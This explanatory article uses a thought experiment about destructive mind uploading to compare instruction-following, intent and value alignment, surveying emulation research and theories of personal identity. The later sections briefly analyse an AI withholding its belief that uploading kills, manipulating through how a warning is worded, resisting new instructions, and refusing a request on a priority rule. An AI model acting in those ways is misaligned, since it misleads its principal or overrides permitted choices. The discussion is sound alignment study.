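# Should an AI upload someone if it believes uploading will kill them? Intent alignment and value alignment compared

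## The request and the alignment targets it tests

The uploading request is a thought experiment about AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. A person asks an AI to scan their brain, which destroys it, and run the scanned brain on a computer. The person expects to survive as the computer model, but the AI, which understands the procedure far better, believes they will die. Whether the AI should go ahead depends on what its builders made it aim at, and three aims that alignment researchers have proposed may give different answers.

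### The base case

Ana is 70 and healthy. She asks a superintelligent AI for a destructive upload. She expects to lose consciousness in the clinic and wake up as the emulation, with her memories and plans intact. Only the AI can carry out the procedure reliably. It believes the procedure will kill Ana and leave a copy of her alive.

Because the procedure is reliable, a botched operation is not a concern. Ana and the AI can agree on how the emulation will talk and behave and still disagree about whether Ana will have survived. She is in good health, so the case for uploading her can't be that a doubtful chance of survival is better than none. She also cannot take the request elsewhere, so she will not be uploaded as long as the AI refuses. But Ana will die eventually, and if she is right about uploading, refusal deprives her of whatever life she would have had as an emulation. Nothing in the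 case guarantees that the AI is right, even if it is superintelligent.

### Uploading and the state of brain emulation

A destructive upload scans a brain in enough detail to emulate it on a computer, and destroys the brain in the process. The emulation is the running computer model that results. The term "emulation" is neutral on whether the model is the same person who was scanned, since that is the point in dispute.

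Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches its target's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the target's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Ana is asking for an emulation in this sense. A chatbot that sounds like her would not satisfy her, and the AI does not suspect that she will end up with one.

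The mapping destroys the brain. To trace a brain's wiring down to its synapses, the contacts between neurons, researchers chemically fix the tissue, remove it, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them one by one. Zanichelli and colleagues call this process inherently destructive. Researchers do it only after death, whereas Ana would be alive when her procedure began.

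No one can yet upload a person. Complete synapse-level wiring maps, known as connectomes, exist only for small animals. The 2024 map of an adult female fruit fly's brain has 139,255 neurons, according to the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*, presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. The largest piece of human brain mapped in such detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole, and as of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, people had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. A wiring map alone is also not enough to run a brain. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed a complete fly brain emulation in a virtual body, according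 to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon built on a published model that uses measured wiring and contact counts but gives every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, because no one can measure these cell by cell. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reviewed a later wave of fly-brain demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". At human scale, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024, at 1/120th of natural speed and with wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which describes this work, the first human brain could plausibly run on a computer within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

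### Three alignment targets

An alignment target is what an AI's builders make it aim at, such as instructions, someone's wishes or good outcomes. The principal is the person or organization whose instructions or wishes the AI serves. In the base case, Ana is both the requester and the principal, so the AI isn't also serving a hospital, company or government with its own rules.

The choice of target usually makes no visible difference. If Ana asks for a train ticket to Lisbon, an AI will buy it whether it aims to do what she says, what she wants or what is good. The target affects what the AI does only when these three differ.

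An instruction-following AI aims to carry out its principal's instructions as the principal meant them. Seth Herd, in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, expects developers to try this target first for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can think and learn about anything much as a person can. He calls the approach "do what I mean and check", in which the AI confirms an instruction before acting on it. The AI learns what people tend to mean by their words, but it does not try to infer their deeper wants and act on those instead. Herd compares it to a good employee who is sure that the boss, deep down, wants a vacation, but who still will not arrange a month's cover without asking. Being helpful is not one of the AI's goals, because its builders do not want it to decide what "helpful" means.

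The appeal of instruction-following is mostly practical. Builders can launch such a system without having solved ethics, and it stops when its principal tells it to. Herd acknowledges the drawback that power stays with fallible humans, and he thinks pausing development altogether would probably be wiser. He claims only that instruction-following is a better bet than attempting value alignment.

Intent alignment aims at what the principal wants rather than what the principal says. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined an AI in 2018 as aligned with its operator H when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an AI buys apples because it thinks H likes them, though H really prefers oranges. The AI is still aligned because it was trying to give H what H wanted, even though it had a false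 belief about what that was. Christiano allows for moral and psychological mistakes in the same way, and he separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from that of finding out which thing is right.

An AI could therefore have perfectly good motives toward Ana and still be wrong about whether uploading kills her. The phrase "what H wants" raises another difficulty, and Christiano considers it more problematic than the word "trying". Ana wants to be uploaded and wants to go on living, and she sees these as the same wish. If the AI is right that uploading would kill her, they are different wishes, and granting the first makes the second impossible. The 2018 definition does not settle which wish an intent-aligned AI should serve.

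A value-aligned AI acts on good values of its own, such as concern for people's welfare and freedom, and not only on its principal's wishes. Herd describes the goal as a "sovereign" AGI with human values, which would act well without anyone's orders. He doubts that anyone is close to knowing what such a system should do far into the future, or how to specify it precisely enough. Ana's case shows the difficulty in a single decision. An AI that cared only about keeping people alive would refuse her, while one that cared only about their freedom to choose would start the scan. Any plausible set of good values includes some of both concerns, so calling an AI "value-aligned" does not settle whether it should upload her, and an AI that refuses Ana for her own good could be accused of paternalism.

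### One name for two targets

Writers on alignment often use "intent alignment" for both following instructions and doing what the principal wants. In a footnote, Herd treats instruction-following as a subset of Christiano's intent alignment, which he reads broadly enough to include value alignment. Another usage groups following a person's instructions with doing what that person wants now, and contrasts both with value alignment. This grouping is harmless for many purposes. For example, someone who worries about an AI seizing power may care a lot about whether it answers to a human at all, and less about whether it follows that human's instructions or their wishes.

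The ambiguity in "intent-aligned" matters here. Ana gives a clear instruction and means it. An AI that goes by what she meant by her words already has most of its answer, subject to checking. An AI that goes by what she wants has to consider why she wants the upload, and it believes the procedure will kill her before she gets what she is after. If "intent-aligned" covers both AIs, two people can disagree about whether an intent-aligned AI would upload Ana and both be right about the AI they have in mind. This case needs the narrower sense, in which an intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants, which may differ from the words of the request.

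### How uploading differs from other dangerous requests

Most requests for dangerous things are poor tests of an alignment target. A patient who asks a doctor for a lethal drug wants to die, and they agree about what the drug does. A climber who goes up without a rope accepts a known risk for the sake of the climb. Ana wants more life, possibly much more, and does not think she is giving up any of it. She and the AI disagree about whether she will survive, though they may value her survival equally.

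That disagreement is hard to settle with evidence. If Ana were about to drink antifreeze because she thought it was medicine, the AI could explain the toxicology to her. But she and the AI already expect the emulation to say that it is Ana and to remember making the request. Theories of personal identity, which try to explain what makes someone the same person over time, give different answers in cases like hers. In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley proposes that anyone who uploads destructively should pass on their vote and human rights to the upload, which society would then count as one individual. A legal system with this rule would treat the emulation much as Ana expects. But Dearnaley bases the rule on people's sense of fairness and the need to count each individual once. Someone could accept the rule and his reasons for it and still think that Ana had died, because people also pass things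 on to their heirs when they die.

Expert opinion gives the AI little to cite. Zanichelli and colleagues expressly leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their survey of the field. Experts disagree even on the narrower question of whether a well-preserved brain keeps enough information to be revived in the future. Discover Magazine's *Reviving a Preserved Human Brain May Sound Far-Fetched* describes a survey in which 334 US physicians put the chance at 25.5 percent overall, while neuroscientists in a 2025 survey put it at 40 percent. These figures concern what should be the easier question, and they do not bear on Ana's odds because her case assumes that the scan captures everything it needs to.

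A destructive upload is also irreversible. Dearnaley allows for a non-destructive kind, which would leave Ana alive beside the copy, able to talk to it and reconsider what she believed about it. A destructive upload would give neither her that chance nor the AI any feedback. If the AI was right that uploading would kill her, only the emulation would remain, and it would sincerely report a success. More uploads would only produce more such reports. A refusal is easier to reverse because Ana can ask again at 71, though she cannot keep asking forever.

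Finally, the base case assumes that uploading Ana harms no one else. An AI asked for help with a nerve agent has a reason to refuse, apart from the requester's own good, because the weapon might kill other people. Uploading might also endanger others. Dearnaley argues that uploads could duplicate themselves, run faster than biological people and improve themselves until they outcompeted everyone else, and he regards human uploading as a lot more dangerous than artificial intelligence. The base case therefore allows only one emulation, which runs at ordinary speed and makes no copies. Any reason the AI has to refuse Ana must then come from what she meant by her request, what she wants or what would be good for her.

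## Why an AI might believe that uploading kills

Ana's AI might believe the upload will kill her for any of three reasons. It might think the scan will lose something that matters, such as memories the scanner cannot read. It might think the emulation will not be conscious, so no one will experience Ana's new life. Or it might accept that the emulation will be conscious and remember her past, but think it will be someone else.

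The AI's greater knowledge matters more for some of these reasons than for others. Experiments could show whether a scan loses memories. They could also help determine whether the emulation is conscious, but only when combined with philosophical assumptions. If the dispute is over whether the emulation is Ana, there may be no empirical fact that would settle it. If Ana is mistaken, the kind of mistake she is making also depends on why the AI believes uploading will kill her.

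### Loss in the scan

The base case assumes that the scan captures everything it needs to. A real AI would have to establish this, and neuroscientists disagree about what that would require. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024, 33 recruited from researchers on the physical basis of memory and 279 from the abstracts of a computational and systems neuroscience conference. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in how neurons connect and how strong the connections are, rather than of molecular details. But only 45.6 percent agreed that a static snapshot of a whole brain, biomolecules included, would in principle be enough to read out even one specific memory, and 32.1 percent disagreed.

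The researchers also asked respondents to imagine having a detailed structural map of one animal's brain, plus recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. Respondents then estimated the probability that someone could in theory use this data to build an emulation that "accurately reproduces the long-term memory behavior of the original brain". The median answer was 40 percent. It rose to 62 percent when respondents imagined also having electrical recordings from the same animal's brain cells. The second scenario is closer to Ana's, because she is alive and the AI could record her brain activity before scanning her brain.

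Respondents disagreed more than the medians show. They estimated the probability that a brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the brain chemically and then stores it at low temperature, would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median was 41 percent, but the answers clustered around 75 percent and 10 percent. Response rates were low, at 12.1 percent for the memory researchers and 7.3 percent for the conference group. The emulation questions were about an animal's behaviour, so we can't infer from the answers whether respondents thought an emulation would be conscious or the same individual.

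The AI can already rule out some ways of losing Ana's memories. For example, the procedure would stop her brain's electrical activity, but this alone should not erase her long-term memories. In an operation called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops. According to *Structural brain preservation*, this has no major impact on long-term memory or personality. Short-term memory is more likely to depend on ongoing activity, so Ana might lose her memory of her last few minutes in the clinic.

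Emulating a trained animal would be a more direct test. Researchers could teach a mouse a maze, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation knew the route. With a human emulation, they could check its recollections against diaries and relatives' memories. No one can make either kind of emulation yet. The median respondent in the 2025 survey gave a 50% chance of a mouse emulation by about 2065 and a human one by about 2125. But a superintelligent AI might make them sooner, and Ana could then, in principle, inspect the evidence for its verdict on the scan.

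These tests would not show how much loss amounts to death. People survive strokes and amnesia. If the emulation remembered Ana's whole life but had lost her love of music, the AI would need a view about personal identity, as well as the test results, to conclude that she had died.

### An emulation that feels nothing

Even if the scan is perfect and the emulation talks exactly as Ana would, it might have no experiences. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes two camps of philosophers. Biological theorists hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious, while functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. If the biological theorists are right, uploading ends Ana's experiences and the emulation has none.

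Chalmers thinks the functionalists are closer to the truth. He grants that no one knows how silicon could produce consciousness, but points out that no one knows how neurons do it either. In his main argument, he imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their experience. Their consciousness must then either vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay.

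If consciousness vanished suddenly during gradual neuron replacement, swapping a single neuron, or even part of one, would make the difference between a full inner life and none. Chalmers considers this extremely unlikely. If consciousness faded, the person would at some stage, for example, see in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked as vivid as ever. Chalmers also finds it implausible that a conscious being could be so badly out of touch with its own experience. He concludes that consciousness most likely remains throughout, and that a full upload would therefore be conscious too.

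Chalmers's argument assumes that artificial parts can match neurons exactly. He acknowledges that a program could not replace neurons if they do something no computer can compute. A biological theorist could also accept that the person's experience would fade. On that view, what people believe and say about their experience comes from the brain's functional workings, which the replacement parts preserve, so we should expect the person not to notice. Chalmers's argument makes this view hard to believe but does not refute it.

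*Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, describes a further dispute about what an emulation has to reproduce. Some think an emulation need only capture how each relevant component of the brain turns inputs into outputs. Others think its own components must interact causally as the brain's do, which might require neuromorphic hardware, meaning chips whose physical layout resembles a network of neurons. An AI that held the second view could believe that uploading Ana to an ordinary computer would end her consciousness, but that uploading her to neuromorphic hardware would not.

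Neuroscience can find out which brain processes accompany the experiences people report, and such findings can count against particular theories of consciousness. But the research starts with people whom everyone already takes to be conscious. To apply its results to a computer, the AI would have to assume which features of those brain processes matter. Chalmers points out that there is no "consciousness meter" to settle directly whether an upload is conscious. He predicts that most people will stop doubting it once their friends and relatives have had parts of their brains replaced and still behave normally. He may be right about what people will believe, but the replacement parts would produce normal behaviour whether or not experience had faded.

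### A conscious emulation that is someone else

Even if the emulation is conscious and has experiences just like Ana's, that does not make it Ana. Chalmers imagines a twin who duplicates him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers dies. The two are qualitatively identical, because they have all the same qualities, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two people. Theories of personal identity are about numerical identity.

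Biological theories hold that a person lasts as long as a certain living thing does, usually the whole organism but on some versions the brain. A destructive upload kills Ana on any of these theories, however good the emulation is. An advantage of these theories is their simple account of people as human animals. But Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, describes a case that counts against the whole-organism version. If surgeons could destroy all of someone's body except the brain, and keep the brain working normally, the person's mental life would continue, and it seems hard to deny that the person would survive.

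Psychological theories hold that a person survives through continuity of memory, character, intention and so on, where the later mental states causally depend on the earlier ones. Whether such theories favour uploading, as people often assume, depends on which causes count. Weber distinguishes a narrow version, on which the causal link must run through the same continuing brain or other mental hardware, from a wide version, on which any causal link will do. The emulation satisfies the wide version because it would remember Ana's wedding as a result of the scanner recording the traces the wedding left in her brain. On the narrow version, Ana dies because the hardware that carried her mental life is gone. Weber thinks the narrow version has the best claim to be the standard view of personal identity, so an AI could hold a mainstream psychological theory and still believe that uploading kills.

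On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, subject to some constraints. After a destructive upload, no other being is as closely related to Ana as the emulation, so she survives as the emulation. If the AI had scanned her without harming her, the woman in the clinic would have been the closer continuer, and the emulation would have been someone else.

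Chalmers's argument for pessimism starts from this harmless scan. Ana would sit up afterwards with her body, brain and memories, and it would be natural to say that she was Ana and the emulation was at best a copy. If the emulation is not Ana when her brain survives, it is hard to see how destroying her brain could turn the emulation into her. So the emulation is not Ana after a destructive upload either. A closest-continuer theorist can reject the last step, but must then say that whether the emulation is Ana depends on what happens to a separate body, which Chalmers notes some will find unacceptable.

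Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) offers another way out. Parfit considered fission, in which surgeons transplant each half of a person's brain into a different body and each half carries on the person's mental life. The original person can't be numerically identical to both resulting people, because they are two different people. Yet fission seems nothing like ordinary death, since the person would have survived if only one half had been transplanted successfully. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation R, rather than identity. A person can stand in this relation to more than one future person.

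Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply. After a harmless scan, Ana would have what matters in survival twice, and after a destructive one she would have it once. An AI that agreed with Parfit could think that Ana would, strictly speaking, cease to exist, but that this was about as good for her as ordinary survival. It would then have little reason to object to uploading her, even though it believed uploading would kill her.

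Schneider and Corabi make a different case against survival in *Metaphysics of Uploading*. On one conception, a person is a thing that has mental properties, and for the person to survive, this thing would have to move from the brain into the computer. Ordinary things move along a continuous path, but Ana would have to jump from her skull to the computer without passing through the places in between. Schneider and Corabi call this kind of motion "oddly discontinuous".

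In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) reply that minds do not have locations. On their view, brains instantiate minds, and a computer can instantiate the same mind without anything travelling to it. They add that even replacing neurons in place moves each neuron's function by about 10 to 100 microns, which adds up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres over a whole brain. Adding up these distances is not very persuasive, since many tiny shifts in different places are not one long journey by a person. But their main reply is serious, because the objection from motion works only if a person must have a location, and someone who thinks of a person as a pattern has no reason to accept that.

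### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Chalmers's argument for optimism also uses gradual replacement, this time to show that the person survives as well as the consciousness. He imagines replacing 1 percent of a brain each month, for 100 months, with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that any one replacement kills the patient. If the patient is the same person after each month as before it, the patient at the end is the same person as at the start. Someone who objects that 1 percent is too much can imagine smaller steps, down to single neurons. If replacing one neuron with a perfect substitute could kill someone, the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing all of us.

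Chalmers then speeds up the process. If someone can survive replacement over years, it is hard to see why they could not survive it over hours, minutes or seconds. If they could also survive having the whole brain replaced at once, they could survive an instant destructive upload. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is to reject this final step. Perhaps identity is preserved through the intermediate stages, as a ship remains the same ship when the crew replace its planks one by one, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship.

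Ana's procedure differs even from instant replacement in place, because the AI scans her brain and builds the emulation somewhere else. Wiley and Koene argue that this difference doesn't affect survival. They imagine tiny devices that settle beside every neuron, learn its behaviour, and all take over at once. They compare this with scanning a brain and building an artificial one elsewhere, and stipulate that the two methods produce physically identical artificial brains, so the only remaining difference is how far the new brain is from the old one. They see no distance at which survival could plausibly turn into death, and they find it no more plausible that the new brain would be partly the old person and partly a new one, in proportions that depend on the distance.

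They apply the same reasoning to speed and conclude that gradual replacement has no advantage over scan-and-copy. No measurement of the finished brain could show how quickly it had replaced the old one, so they see no reason to believe in a hidden fact about identity that depends on the rate. Their conclusion implies only that Ana would survive both procedures or neither. An AI that was sure that scan-and-copy kills would therefore have to conclude that gradual replacement kills too.

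Weber disagrees. If a garage replaces a car's parts one at a time over the years, the owner still has the same car, but if it replaces them all overnight, the owner has a new car of the same model. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which an object's earlier states cause its later ones from within. When replacement is slow, each new part has time to become a working part of the object before the next arrives, so the object's current state is always the main cause of its next state.

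He illustrates this with an object made of 100 parts, in which a new part counts as an old one after three units of time. If one part changes per unit, 97 parts are old after ten units. At five per unit, 85 are old, and at ten per unit, 70 are. If every part changes at once, none are old, and the object has no immanent causal link to what was there before. Ana's emulation also lacks this link, because its first state comes from a scanner and a data file. So on Weber's view, a person might survive gradual replacement but die in a destructive scan.

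This shows that it can be rational to prefer the gradual procedure, which is all Weber sets out to prove. It does not show that persons persist in the same way as cars. Chalmers suggests that the question about the ship may partly depend on how we choose to use words, while our own survival seems to be a deeper matter. Weber's model also doesn't specify how long a new part takes to become an old one, and a patient's life could depend on this. Weber accepts that there may be borderline cases of survival. If an AI found his argument convincing, its belief that Ana would die would apply to the procedure she had asked for, and might not extend to other ways of moving her onto a computer.

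### If Ana's own attitudes help to settle it

All of these theories treat Ana's survival as a fact that doesn't depend on what she thinks. David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller rejected this assumption in *How to Be a Conventional Person* (2004). They proposed that a person is a conscious being combined with a set of conventions, which help determine what the person can survive. These include looking forward to a future being's experiences, saving money for its old age, and holding it responsible for what an earlier being did. We rarely notice these conventions because people share them in everyday life. For example, everyone plans for whoever will wake up in their bed tomorrow. In unfamiliar cases such as uploading, the conventions are not yet settled.

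If society's conventions determine whether a person survives uploading, Ana could be wrong about whether she will survive, because she might live somewhere that treats emulations as heirs. But each person's own attitudes might count instead. Ana looks forward to waking up as the emulation, plans its first month, and cares about its future as hers. On this private version of conventionalism, her attitudes are part of what makes the emulation Ana. Someone who regarded uploading with horror and thought of the emulation as an impostor would die in the same procedure. An AI that told them both "this will kill you" would be right about that person and wrong about Ana.

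It would then be impossible, or at least much harder, for Ana to be wrong about this part of the question. But the AI could still be right that uploading will kill her, because the scan might be defective or the emulation might have no experiences, and her attitudes can't change either. Her attitudes might also rest on a factual mistake. Suppose she looks forward to waking up as the emulation only because she thinks her soul will move into it, and would stop if she learned that it won't. It is then unclear whether her present attitude counts or the one she would have if she knew more.

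Many people will object that nobody can escape death by changing their mind. A man facing a firing squad doesn't survive by deciding to regard his brother as himself. A conventionalist can answer that the brother has none of the man's memories or plans, and that attitudes can only settle cases where there is already a great deal of continuity, as there is in uploading. But the conventionalist must still claim that, of two people with equally faithful emulations, one could survive and the other die solely because of how they felt beforehand.

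### Why a trial would not settle the matter

The AI couldn't find out whether uploading kills by uploading a volunteer and asking how it went, because the emulation would report success whether or not the volunteer had survived. If the volunteer had died and the emulation were a conscious copy, it would have the volunteer's memories, including the memory of expecting to wake up. Even an emulation with no experiences would report success, because it would reproduce the processes that produce the volunteer's speech.

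Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, shows why the answer is uninformative:

odds of survival after the report = odds before the report × (probability of the report if the volunteer survived ÷ probability of the report if the volunteer died)

For a faithful emulation, both probabilities on the right are close to 1, so the odds barely change. If the AI thought beforehand that the volunteer had a 20 percent chance of surviving, it should still think so afterwards. The AI could learn only about the quality of the scan from the report. For example, if the emulation had forgotten its childhood or could not finish a sentence, the AI would learn that the scan had gone wrong.

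Volunteers could not settle the question by being uploaded either. Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, imagines a scientist who claims to have uploaded him and says that he can't tell the two apart. Knight replies that he can, because he is not having the experiences of the one in the computer. He can make this comparison only because he is still alive. Someone killed by a destructive upload could not report that it had failed. The emulation couldn't tell by introspection, since a conscious copy would feel the same relief at waking up as a survivor would.

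After a non-destructive trial, the upload and the person in the original body would disagree about whether it had worked. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that Koene founded, critics of uploading accept that the upload would feel the procedure had worked and the original would be equally convinced that it had failed, but they give precedence to the original's judgement. Carboncopies objects to this preference. But optimists and pessimists would both have predicted these two statements before the trial, so the statements give neither side a reason to change its mind. Wiley (2019) complains in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity* that people in this debate take every conclusion as support for the model of identity they already held.

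A superintelligent AI would therefore have little more evidence than Ana about who the emulation is, so any advantage would have to come from better reasoning. It might notice that a theory has unacceptable consequences in a case no philosopher has considered, or that two apparently rival theories can't both be coherent. That could be a good reason to trust the AI, but Ana couldn't test its conclusion by experiment.

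### What philosophers believe

With no decisive experiment available, the AI could look at what philosophers think. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the results of a 2020 survey, which 1,785 of the 7,685 invited philosophers took. One of its 60 additional questions, as worded in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" Each additional question went to a random sixth of the respondents, but respondents could choose to answer more, so typically about 1,100 people saw each one. A little over half of those who answered the uploading question accepted or leaned toward death, and a little over a quarter accepted or leaned toward survival.

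The result was much closer for teletransportation, in which a machine destroys a person and builds a duplicate out of new matter. There, 40.1 percent chose death and 35.2 percent survival. Both procedures destroy the original and make a copy, but only uploading puts the copy on a computer. The gap suggests that many philosophers who say uploading kills doubt the emulation would be conscious, or think the change from flesh to computer matters in some other way. This evidence is limited, because the two questions did not go to the same set of respondents, and respondents were not asked to give reasons for their answers about uploading. The uploading question also didn't specify whether the replacement was gradual, which on Weber's view could change the answer.

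Respondents' general theories of identity do not explain why a majority said that uploading is death. The psychological view was the most popular, with 43.7 percent, against 19.1 percent for the biological view and 14.9 percent for the view that identity is a further fact beyond both biology and psychology. Chalmers cites an earlier survey, from 2009, in which 67 percent of those who favoured a psychological view said that people survive teletransportation and 22 percent said that they die. The answers of those 22 percent may be consistent, since the narrow psychological view implies that teletransportation kills.

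These percentages show that both the AI's belief and Ana's would be respectable, though the AI can't read a probability directly off them. Chalmers is most inclined to think that people would survive destructive uploading, but he is unsure enough that he would hesitate before undergoing it. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has turned this sort of doubt into a wager against uploading.

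## What an instruction-following AI does with the request

An instruction-following AI can firmly believe that uploading will kill Ana and still have no objection to doing it, because keeping her alive is not one of its goals. Its belief matters only if it bears on what she meant by her request or on another instruction she has given. In Herd's "do what I mean and check", the belief becomes relevant when the AI checks its understanding of the request with her.

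### From the request to the scan

Herd's descriptions form a sequence, though he does not set out a fixed procedure. The AI works out what the instruction means, predicts the consequences of carrying it out, tells the principal what they would want to know, asks for confirmation, and then acts. Much of this behaviour also comes from instructions. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd suggests that the people in charge of an AI should tell it to be truthful, to check before doing anything consequential, and to run internal reviews that predict the consequences of its plans.

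Ana knows that a destructive upload destroys her brain, and she is asking for one. But she also expects to survive it, and her exact wording could make survival part of the instruction. If she said "scan my brain and run the emulation", the AI could do it. If she said "move me into the computer so that I go on living", the AI would think she had asked for something impossible, because it believes uploading will kill her. Ana may never have chosen between these two requests, because she believes that scanning her brain and running the emulation will keep her alive. Herd's good employee handles this kind of gap by checking with the boss. When told to set up a European division, the employee brings the boss possible plans instead of committing to one, because each plan has side effects that the boss may care about.

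The AI then predicts that the scan will succeed and that the emulation will thank it. For most tasks, an AI can sensibly check a plan by asking whether its principal will be happy with the result. Here that check would give the AI no reason to warn Ana, because the emulation will be happy whether or not uploading kills her. The AI has something to report only if it counts her death as a consequence of the plan.

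Ana would want to know that the AI expects the upload to kill her. Herd treats "Tell me what you really want and believe" as one more instruction an AI can follow, so an AI with standing orders to be honest has to tell her. It should also tell her why it expects this. If it thinks the scan will lose her memories, she could wait for a better scanner, but waiting won't help if it thinks the emulation will be someone else. The AI should also word the warning carefully, since a superintelligence can manipulate a person by how it phrases a warning.

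If an AI carries out instructions literally and never volunteers what it believes, it uploads Ana when she says "upload me". It has not lied to her, because she never asked whether she would survive. If its belief is right, she dies without learning that the only expert she consulted expected her to. Her emulation might find out later by asking whether the AI had ever doubted that the procedure would work. Herd's AI can have the same belief about uploading and the same lack of concern for Ana's survival, but it has to tell her what it believes and then wait for her answer.

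### If Ana confirms

Ana might call off the upload when the AI tells her "I believe this will kill you". She might also agree with the AI and want to go ahead anyway, perhaps because she shares Parfit's view that the emulation would give her what matters in survival. The AI can easily follow either answer. In the base case, though, she says the AI is wrong and tells it to start.

Herd's AI checks with Ana because it may have misunderstood her. Once she has heard the warning and repeated her request, there is little doubt about what she is telling it to do, so it uploads her, even though it still thinks she is wrong about what will happen to her. Similarly, a good employee who thought the European division would lose money would tell the boss so, then set it up if the boss insisted.

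Before starting, the AI could ask Ana, "Do you want me to do this even if I'm right?" This is a better question than "Are you sure?" because her answer would show whether her instruction depends on her surviving. If she says yes, the AI can go ahead. If she says "No, but you're not right", she wants the upload only if she will survive it, and they disagree about whether she will. The aim of following instructions does not settle whose belief the AI should use. A passenger who tells a pilot to take off only if the weather is safe is leaving the judgement about the weather to the pilot. Ana is not clearly leaving the judgement about her survival to the AI, because she has just heard its view and rejected it. Herd's AI has no motive except to take and follow commands, so it would probably treat her answer as a command to go ahead, but with a weaker mandate than if she had said yes.

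*Intent alignment seems incoherent*, a 2025 critique of this family of alignment targets, points out that the AI must at some point stop asking for clarification and act, because each clarification comes in ordinary language and has ambiguities of its own. An AI that asked Ana to reconfirm every morning for a year would in effect have refused her.

### Standing instructions

Suppose Ana told the AI a year ago, "Never let me die by mistake." Herd's AI has to consider what its principal has told it in the past as well as what she tells it now, so the old instruction still counts.

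A man with a nut allergy tells his assistant never to let him eat nuts by mistake. Months later he asks for a slice of cake and insists it has no nuts, but the assistant has read the label and knows it does. If the assistant handed over the cake because he seemed sure, the instruction would be useless, since people eat nuts by mistake when they believe there are none. The instruction works only if the assistant acts on their own belief rather than the man's. Ana likewise gave her instruction for occasions when she was wrong about a danger, and the AI thinks this is one of them. Her own instruction therefore gives it a reason not to upload her.

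Ana can still get the upload by withdrawing the old instruction. The AI should tell her about the conflict and ask which instruction she wants it to follow. She might reply that she still doesn't want to die by mistake and isn't about to. The man with the allergy could read the label to see whether he was wrong, but Ana has no similar way to check. She might also explain that she was thinking of gas leaks and wrong pills, and never meant to let the AI overrule her on a philosophical question. The AI would then know that the old instruction doesn't apply to uploading. If she had added "even if I later tell you otherwise", the AI would need a rule for whether to follow her earlier or her present wishes.

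Herd proposed ranking instructions in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), though for a different purpose. An AI trained to carry out the last instruction it received has a reason to resist new ones, because a new instruction could stop it from finishing its current task. Herd would therefore give the AI standing instructions in order of priority: first, shut down if told to; second, remain open to future instructions from its principal; and only then, carry out the latest instruction. He admits this feels like a clumsy hack.

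This ranking could lead the AI to refuse Ana's request. If the AI believes that uploading Ana will kill her, it also believes that she will never give it another instruction. Uploading her may then conflict with remaining open to her future instructions, which ranks higher than today's request. The AI would refuse in order to keep its source of instructions, even if it didn't care whether she lived. On a weaker reading, "remaining open" only means that the AI must not block new instructions, and it could still upload her. A developer who used Herd's list would need to choose between these readings.

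The emulation would also start giving orders as soon as it woke up. Herd's open questions about principals include how an AI should identify them, what it should do if they are missing or dead, and how authority passes to someone else. An AI that believed Ana had died would have no obvious reason to obey the emulation unless she had named it as her successor. She would be wise to name it, even though she might find this absurd because she expects to be the emulation.

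### The case for complying

The simplest argument for uploading Ana after a warning is that it is her life. She is asking for something that affects no one else, she has heard the strongest reason against it, and she disagrees. Respecting her decision also doesn't require the AI's builders to settle what personal identity is. An instruction-following AI needs a theory of identity only to decide what to warn her about. An AI that refuses her has to act on a theory, which its builders must either choose themselves or trust the AI to get right.

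Herd's own argument is about building AI safely in general. He claims, without giving a source, that language models in 2024 already understood what people meant more than 90 percent of the time. He thinks this might be enough if the principal asks the AI a lot of questions and is willing to shut it down and re-engineer it, since people and the AI can then improve an alignment that starts out only roughly right. Suppose the builders had accidentally given Ana's AI a bad theory of identity. If the AI followed instructions, the theory would show up in its warning, which she could dispute or ignore. An AI that acted on its own values, and that nobody could overrule, would refuse everyone who asked.

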